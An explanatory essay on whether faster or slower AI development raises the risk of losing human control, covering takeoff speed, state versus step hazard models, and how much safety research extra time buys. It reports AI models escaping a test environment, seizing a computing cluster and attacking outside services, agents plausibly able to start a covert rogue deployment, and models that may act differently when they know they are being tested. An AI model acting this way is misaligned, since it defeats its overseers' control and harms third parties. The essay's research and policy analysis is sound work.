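# How the speed of AI development affects the risk that humans lose control

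## What would it mean to lose control, and what does "faster" mean?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems are called the frontier, and they include models that a company uses internally but has not released. Many researchers fear that AI far more capable than today's could escape human control, and they disagree about whether developing it more slowly would help. Slower development gives people more time to find and fix faults, but it also gives less careful rivals time to catch up and delays new medicines and other benefits. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put their number at more than 1,300.

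Both "losing control" and "faster" cover several different things, and some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different ones.

### Losing control, at once or by degrees

Loss of control is a lasting state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that shape events. It could happen suddenly or slowly.

The sudden version starts with a failure of alignment, which is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in directly, so the finished model may pursue something that merely coincided with high scores during training. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that can break into networks, copy itself to other machines and obtain money could escape its developers' control. Many such systems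 acting together might overpower the institutions that would otherwise stop them.

Some early steps toward loss of control have already appeared on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. IFP recounts that in July, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of this was loss of control in the sense used here, because it did not last. It helps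 show how such an event might begin, but gives little evidence about whether one could succeed.

In the gradual version, companies, courts, ministries and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply. Eventually, people cannot take the decisions back without wrecking the services they depend on. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It does not require any system to escape, and every system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked, so successful alignment would not rule it out.

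### Keeping control and losing what matters

Value loss is a future in which what humans care about, or would care about on reflection, no longer shapes what happens. A successful takeover by misaligned AI would probably cause value loss, so many writers treat the two as one danger, but either can happen without the other.

People can suffer value loss while keeping control of AI. Suppose a country's citizens have a working off switch for every AI system they use, but for thirty years they have taken their news, schooling and much of their companionship from systems tuned to hold their attention. They could redirect these systems at any time, but they never want to, because the systems have shaped what they want. If they would have been appalled by this on clear reflection, they have suffered value loss. A less exotic case is a company whose internal models are far ahead of anything the public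 has, which IFP lists among the serious risks of automated AI research. The company's leaders could keep full control of their systems and use them to make everyone else's wishes irrelevant.

In the reverse case, humans can no longer correct the AI systems, but the systems still protect what people care about because their training happened to succeed. Whether anything has gone wrong is a philosophical question. People who value self-government will say that part of what matters has already been lost. Others may still worry because, if the systems' values turned out to be slightly wrong, no one could correct them.

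### Three meanings of speed

"Faster" may refer to the date of arrival: how soon AI of some given ability exists. Most public forecasts are about this.

"Faster" may also refer to how steeply capability rises during takeoff, the period between AI that automates most AI research work and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar interval in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, from human-level AI to radically superhuman AI. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The length of a takeoff matters for control because it limits how people can respond. For example, a legislature has time to act during a takeoff that lasts a decade, but not during one that lasts an afternoon.

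"Faster" may also refer to how little time the world spends at each level of capability before the next one arrives. This is separate from how steep the takeoff is overall. Of two takeoffs that each last three years, one might move through the levels in even steps, while the other stays at a fairly harmless level for almost the whole time and passes through the dangerous ones in the last few months.

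A policy can push these quantities in opposite directions. Suppose that without intervention, AI automates most AI research in two years, reaches the level of top experts in about half of all fields eighteen months later, and surpasses them in nearly every field eighteen months after that. Now suppose governments ban large training runs for three years, starting today, while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers have several times the computing power they would have had at the same stage, and they go through the takeoff in one year instead of three. (Such a stock of unused computing power is called an overhang.) In a third scenario, governments impose limits only once the takeoff has begun. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

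| | No intervention | Three-year ban now | Limits during takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 2 |
| AI matches top experts in half of all fields | Year 3.5 | Year 5.5 | Year 5 |
| AI outdoes top experts at nearly everything | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Length of the takeoff period | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |

Both policies delay the most capable AI by one year. The ban adds three years with systems like today's, then leaves six months for each later stage. The limits add no time before the takeoff but stretch it to four years. For three of those years, AI can do most AI research but has not yet matched experts in half of all fields. Both policies "slow down" AI, so that description alone doesn't distinguish them. The ban need not produce so large a jump, because the size of the jump depends on how many chips pile up and how much difference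 they make.

### What developers do with computing power

Frontier AI runs on specialised chips in very large data centres, and a developer has to divide a limited supply of them among competing uses. Some chips run models for customers, which brings in the revenue. Others are used for capability research, which means running many experiments to find better training methods and then, at much greater expense, training the next model. Others are used for safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause catastrophe. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study their inner workings (interpretability) and look for training methods that produce the intended goals.

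Companies can often move the same chips between uses, so the speed of the frontier depends on both how much computing power a company has and how it divides that power. IFP bases its version of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the frontier advances, on this flexibility. Under its proposal, once automated research crosses a danger threshold, developers would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing applications or making further research safer, so customers might see more AI. IFP says capabilities could still improve much faster than they do now.

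### Why AI can speed up its successors

AI developers increasingly use their own models for capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and that a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will be able to do more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032.

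Bostrom expressed the underlying idea as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as humans supply the effort, it grows about as fast as a company can hire and buy chips. Once AI supplies it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If optimization power divided by recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the fraction grows faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough, each doubling takes longer, even with machines doing research around the clock.

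The feedback is tiny until AI does a large part of the work. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its engineers spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its labour, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point past which the system drives most of its further improvement. According to the guide, the book had not shown why a project would get there quickly, and in 2014 nobody had measurements to settle the question.

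Some measurements now exist, but all are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, used standard economic models to infer from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

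A broader estimate came in November from METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities there have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders have limited means of checking this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The research group Epoch AI, whose benchmarks are independent of the companies, had seen no recent speedup as of August, according to IFP. The two findings may be compatible. Mowshowitz points out that a chart of released models alone can look like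 one jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

A twofold speedup so far does not mean that later doublings will take less time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour must increase total research effort, and more effort must produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks the METR study shows that the first link is much stronger than expected. The second link is in doubt because AI research needs experiments, which need chips, and ten thousand extra researchers sharing the same chips may achieve little. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a chip shortage limits progress immediately, but a shortage could still limit it later, and Davidson calls a self-accelerating explosion "far from inevitable".

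### The present pace

The most widely used measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the task took people. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so they are more comparable to those of a freelancer or a new hire than an experienced employee.

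The longest measured horizon was about five hours in January 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the second number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the margin of error ran from 5.3 hours to 66. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on the original chart doubled every four months, and the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, while doubling every seven months, the figure IFP still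 uses, would mean growing a little more than threefold.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

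It is also unclear how much further the horizon has to rise before it stops mattering. Cotra observes that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A month's work can be broken into pieces, but five people cannot split the debugging of one failing test. Agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully succeed, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

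Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, and the evidence on whether AI models have it is mixed. In a test at Anthropic that IFP describes, models working for five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers. The METR update included tasks closer to choosing the problem, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's own researchers scored these evaluations and found none useful, according to Newsroom America.

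## How can speed change the total risk at all?

AI development passes through much the same levels of capability whether it is fast or slow. If each level carried a fixed danger, going through them in two years would be as risky as going through them in ten. Speed changes the total risk only if some of the danger, or some of the protection against it, depends on how much time passes.

### State risk and step risk

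In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020), comes from moving into a new situation. For example, most of the danger of surgery comes from having the operation, whether it takes place this year or next.

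State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous situation quickly. Step risk alone is no reason to hurry or to wait, though waiting helps if people use the time to make the step safer. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it, and this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable.

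AI development itself carries both kinds of risk, although Bostrom was comparing AI with dangers from elsewhere. Training a model stronger than any before it is a step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Running that model in thousands of companies is a state risk, because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

### Adding up the hazard

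Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines both kinds in an economic model of the takeoff period, in which the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The model uses a hazard rate, which is how likely the catastrophe is to strike in a given month if it has not struck already. At any moment,

Hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the monthly risk from operating a model at the current capability level. Step hazard is the risk per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed gives a monthly risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard.

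Adding up the hazard rate over all the months of the takeoff gives the total hazard, H. This can be greater than one, so it is not itself a probability. The conversion is

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than the total because the catastrophe can happen only once.

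Suppose that development goes at half the speed and nobody learns anything about safety. The world spends twice as long at each level of capability, so the total state hazard doubles. The monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. Slowing down therefore makes the takeoff more dangerous. In this model, a steady slowdown can make the takeoff safer only if some protection improves during the extra time.

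The table uses invented numbers to show how much protection that takes. Capability rises at a steady pace over either 18 or 36 months. The state hazard is 0.5% a month at every capability level, and the steps carry a total hazard of 0.3 before any protection. Safety research removes the remaining hazard at a constant rate of zero, 3% or 8% a month. Each cell shows the state part plus the step part, followed by the probability of catastrophe.

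| Hazard removed by safety research | Rise lasts 18 months | Rise lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, or 32% | 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, or 38% |
| 3% a month | 0.07 + 0.23 = 0.30, or 26% | 0.11 + 0.18 = 0.29, or 25% |
| 8% a month | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21, or 19% | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, or 15% |

With no learning, the slower rise is six points riskier. With learning at 3% a month, the two are almost equal. The slower rise still has more state hazard, but developers take most of the steps with more safety knowledge, so the steps add less risk. The break-even rate is about 2.6% a month, and at 8% the slower rise is four points safer.

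These numbers are biased towards slow development in one respect, because they are based on the assumptions that a month of safety research achieves as much on weak models as on strong ones, and that everything learned about early models still protects against later ones. Nobody has measured how fast safety research actually removes hazard.

The example also spreads the danger evenly across levels, but a real slowdown would add more time at some levels than at others. Gan describes a scenario in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving large shares of computing power for customers and safety work stretches the takeoff to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while making developers do their research with AI models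 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points. The second policy raises the risk more because it adds time late in the takeoff, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during it. Unused computing power builds up during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level. This lowers the risk only because Gan assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous.

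### Why faster growth can lower lifetime risk

The case for speed is stronger over the long run, because a world that delays new technology still faces the dangers it already has. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies how the growth of technology as a whole affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

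Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year before the danger becomes negligible. If that stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If it lasts 50 years, the chance is about 10%. Faster growth may therefore raise the risk in the next decade by bringing the dangerous stage forward, but still lower the total risk by shortening that stage.

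If instead the danger never fades enough for the total hazard to be finite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that. In this model, acceleration can never reduce the chance of long-term survival.

Stopping completely is the worst choice, because today's yearly risk then continues forever. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Delaying one technology also doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing. The forum post *safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which delayed nuclear plants while demand for energy kept growing, and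 so led to more coal use.

If the growth rate that minimises risk is above zero, permanent stagnation is not the safest option. It could still be safest to pause for three years and then resume normal growth, or to develop AI far more slowly than at present. The stronger claim, that any slowdown in a dangerous stage adds risk, holds only if the hazard depends on technology alone.

### How wealth could pay for safety

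The argument needs a reason to expect that the danger will eventually fade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer. In their example, a planner decides what fraction of possible consumption people actually get. Giving up the rest buys safety, either by paying for protection or by leaving risky technology unused. The hazard rate is

Hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

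where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction consumed, and β is greater than both α and 1.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same fraction, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, the fraction halves and the hazard falls to half its original level (2 × ¼ = ½). Better technology is more dangerous in itself, but it also lets people buy enough safety to more than offset the added danger.

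A planner will move toward the safer choice as society gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty and the future they stand to lose is worth more to them. The hazard can therefore rise for a time and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also used it to describe pollution. It was already the main idea of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, from 2019. Faster growth makes the decline come sooner. It can also lower the hazard before anyone is richer, because people will give up more today to protect a future they expect to be better.

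This can work even if the planner does not care about distant generations, but extra consumption has to lose its value quickly enough as incomes rise. Otherwise, people keep choosing consumption over safety, and the hazard falls too slowly for humanity to survive in the long run.

Economic history gives the idea some support. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. But how countries behave as they become richer over many years may be a poor guide to what companies will do during a takeoff that lasts months.

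### When the danger comes from progress itself

Faster development does less to reduce risk if most of the danger comes from transitions between states, because spending less time in each state doesn't avoid any transitions. In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case with a hazard rate proportional to speed raised to some power, ζ (zeta). Since faster development also takes less time, the total transition risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

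Gan assumes that ζ is 1, in which case speed makes no difference to the total risk. The economist Charles Jones has compared this kind of risk to Russian roulette, in which each experiment is one pull of the trigger and its danger does not depend on when the others happen. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when people run them at the same time than one after another. This could easily be true of AI, because a developer working on several new kinds of model at once has fewer people to watch each of them, and an accident with one can disrupt the response to an accident with another.

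Such a value gives slow development an advantage even without safety learning. In the worked example above, with ζ set to 2 and no safety learning, stretching the rise from 18 to 36 months cuts the step hazard from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the state hazard from 0.09 to 0.18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 32% to 28%. It is lowest when the rise takes about 33 months. Beyond that, the state hazard grows by more than the step hazard falls.

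Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion more generally. In a passage from the latest version of their paper, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they find that transition risk can put an upper limit on the safest growth rate, but that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add that faster growth may still lower total risk when ζ is above 1, if the prospect of a richer future leads the planner to spend more on safety. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, but it also matters for pauses. If ζ is well above 1, the fast catch-up that lowers risk in Gan's scenario could raise it instead.

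### Where the assumption about policy fails for AI

The hopeful version of the growth argument assumes a planner who sees the danger, weighs it against the whole society's future and adjusts safety spending without delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if safety policy follows a fixed schedule instead. In their example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, which shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k is 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

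Faster growth is fatal in this model because it brings danger sooner without speeding up protection, which depends on the passage of time. In the earlier models, protection came from technology or the wealth it brings, so faster growth brought that sooner too. AI has some protection of each kind. Laws, inspection regimes and the gradual growth of human understanding depend mostly on time, while tools such as AI models that check other AI models' work become available as AI grows more capable. Much of the disagreement about speed is about which kind will do more to keep AI under control.

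Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that the results favouring speed apply only if every technology affecting the hazard speeds up together. AI that automates AI research would speed up AI first, and might leave courts, vaccine factories and network security close to their old pace for some time.

Also, no single planner decides how much risk to take. A company that risks everyone's future collects the revenue if things go well but bears only a small part of the loss if they go badly. It may also believe a rival will take the same risk anyway. Both incentives can stay the same even as its owners become much richer.

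Even a well-meaning planner might not have time to respond. The wealth effect depends on people getting richer, or at least confidently expecting to. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, and most of the wealth that AI could produce would come after that. The planner would also need to know how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard by a given amount. The growth model assumes this is known. A government can keep a dangerous AI model out of use if it recognises the danger, but it doesn't know how much it would have to spend on alignment to make such a model safe.

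None of this proves that slower AI development is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft allows that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Both conditions may well hold for AI, but the draft's general result cannot show whether they do.

### Weighing one year of delay

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made an early attempt to calculate whether delaying superintelligent AI by one year would raise or lower the total risk of existential catastrophe. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to bring that chance close to zero. If progress is steady, each year of delay would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

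Delay also adds background risk, the danger from everything else while the world waits. McAleese used Ord's estimates for the coming century: about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks combined. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year of delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

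Other new technologies are a much larger danger. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the combined step risk from engineered pandemics and other man-made causes at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity get through those transitions safely, which is a reason to build it first. McAleese concluded that acceleration might reduce total risk if the other step risks are larger than the risk from AI, or are growing. Slowing all the dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones would avoid the problem, but would require much more cooperation.

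On McAleese's own numbers, the case for delay is stronger than a comparison of the two totals suggests. A one-year delay exposes the world to only one more year of the other risks. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, a year of delay adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk and still removes one. Delay stops being the better choice only if the other technologies are about to arrive together, or if a year of alignment research achieves less than a tenth of what McAleese guessed.

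A more serious limitation is that McAleese treats superintelligence as a single event, in which it either causes a catastrophe almost immediately or is aligned and removes all further risks. AI poses no danger before that event in this model, so waiting adds no risk from AI. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, but it does not fit a takeoff in which capable and imperfectly aligned systems are already in use. At the worked example's state hazard of 0.5% a month, holding AI at such a level for a year would add about six percentage points of risk, before counting any benefit from safety research. That is six times what McAleese expected a year of alignment research to remove.

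## How much safety does extra time buy?

McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of all future hazard. They disagree about safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger of present and later systems. In the worked example above, the slower takeoff was safer only if research removed more than about 2.6% of the remaining hazard each month.

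Gan points out that nobody has measured how much extra time reduces the risk of losing control. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks before and after a change in its training. To convert that result into risk, they would need to know how much the change lowers the chance of an irreversible loss of control, which has never happened. Even capabilities, which are easier to test, are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment and colleagues.

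Suppose a government wants to keep the whole industry's hazard below about 5% a month throughout the takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit without any safety research, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a developer that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17 months for all of them. At half that productivity, it would need almost three years. Gan allows 30 months for the whole takeoff because a foreign rival might catch up if it took longer. The government could therefore perhaps stay below its limit at the assumed productivity, but not at half of it.

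### From a judgement to 8.3% a month

Gan's rate comes from two numbers in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The project imagines that outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if an 18-month takeoff runs at full speed. It imagines the chance falling to around 40%, with the US still ahead of China, if these assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps that risk. The project says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

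To turn these into a monthly rate, Gan first converts both probabilities into total hazard, with the formula given earlier. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. Gan then assumes that the regime works like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. Safety research continues at its usual pace during the pause, and development afterwards follows the same path it would have taken without one. If research lowers the hazard at a rate of σ (sigma) a month, then

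0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard of waiting a year with the weakest model of the takeoff. This hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as research continues. The second term is the hazard of the takeoff, reduced by the knowledge gained in the extra year. The equation balances when σ is 0.0861. Waiting then adds 0.018, and the takeoff adds 0.493, compared with 1.386 without the extra year. Each month of research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3%, of all later hazard, so the hazard halves about every eight months.

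The 8.3% therefore comes from applying a model to a judgement, not from an experiment, and it changes a lot if the judgement changes. The same equation would give 3.6% a month if the regime lowered the chance of takeover only to 60%, and 14.5% if it lowered the chance to 20%.

Gan's fit also attributes everything the regime achieves to extra time. The AI Futures Project expects companies under a risk cap to choose safer but more expensive designs, pay for heavier monitoring and withdraw models that they catch misbehaving. If those measures accounted for half of the effect, research would be removing only about 4% of the hazard a month. Gan also assumes that the whole delay comes at the start, when new knowledge protects against the entire takeoff, and this lowers the estimate. If the regime added most of its time later, each month would have to remove more hazard to reach the same 40%.

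### What makes research time productive

Extra time matters most for work that nobody can speed up by adding people or machines. Suppose a safety project would take one team 12 months. Nine of those months go to experiments that many teams could split among them, and three go to steps that must happen in order, such as training a model, finding a fault and training it again. Ten teams could finish in just under four months, but a thousand would still need three.

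If most safety work can be divided up in this way, developers can speed it up with more computing power and need less delay. Anthropic suggests that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), estimates that shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. This is about two thirds of the reduction that the AI Futures Project expects from its regime, although both calculations assume the same 75% starting risk.

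Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer also learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so each increase in that share adds less learning than the one before. The table shows what this implies.

| Share of computing power used for safety research | Speed of learning | Time to halve the hazard |
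|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 5% (Gan's usual share) | 1 | 8 months |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5 months |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 months |

Raising the share of computing power from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, speeds up learning less than threefold. Returns may also diminish over time, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Gan's main scenario leaves this out, so the twelfth month of research removes the same fraction of the hazard as the first.

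Safety researchers' productivity also depends on which models they can use. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the takeoff, partly because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Safety researchers also most need to study capable models, since they cannot examine a dangerous ability in a model that lacks it. But working with such models adds state risk, and many researchers outside the companies have no access to them.

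Rules can widen that gap by accident. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their mandatory safety research, so that they gain nothing by passing off capability research as safety work. It warns that companies might then keep their best code and methods out of those experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the research less relevant to the most advanced AI.

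Finally, lessons from weak models may not hold for strong ones. For example, some safety tests work only if the model does not realise it is being tested, so a test that was reliable on last year's model may mislead on this year's. In an experiment described below, from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible.

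In Gan's model, a year-long pause at the start of the takeoff, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge carries over. If half of it is lost by the time the strongest model arrives, the chance falls only to about 31%.

### How much effort goes into safety

Frontier companies publish little about how much safety research they do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how companies divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research computing power in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Gan's scenario, safety gets about 9% of research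 computing power, so Anthropic's share that week was roughly a third lower.

Safety budgets can grow quickly even if safety's share of spending stays constant. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. If safety kept the same share, its budget would grow just as fast. Gan's model doesn't count this growth, because learning in it depends on the share and not on the amount, so it may be too pessimistic about later research.

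Some safety spending provides protection without producing much new knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power its work requires. Monitoring can catch a misbehaving model today, but a developer has to keep paying for it, and it protects later models only if it still works on them.

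Figures for staff and publications are rougher. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. The analysis counts a short post and a year-long study equally, and Anthropic's share could have fallen only because the company began to publish more about its products.

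All these figures also depend on what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell the two apart. For instance, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### AI models as safety researchers

The shortage of safety researchers would matter less if AI could do their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the test mentioned earlier, in which AI models scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. The test used a small version of the hard problem of how people could train an AI system smarter than they are. In this version, a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is the percentage of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance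 that training closes.

The two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and closed almost the whole gap. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. When all nine started without different suggestions about where to look, they soon settled on similar ideas and so made much less progress.

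The results only partly carried over to other settings. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems the agents had not worked on, but only 47% on coding problems. The second-best method made performance on coding problems worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this trial tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method.

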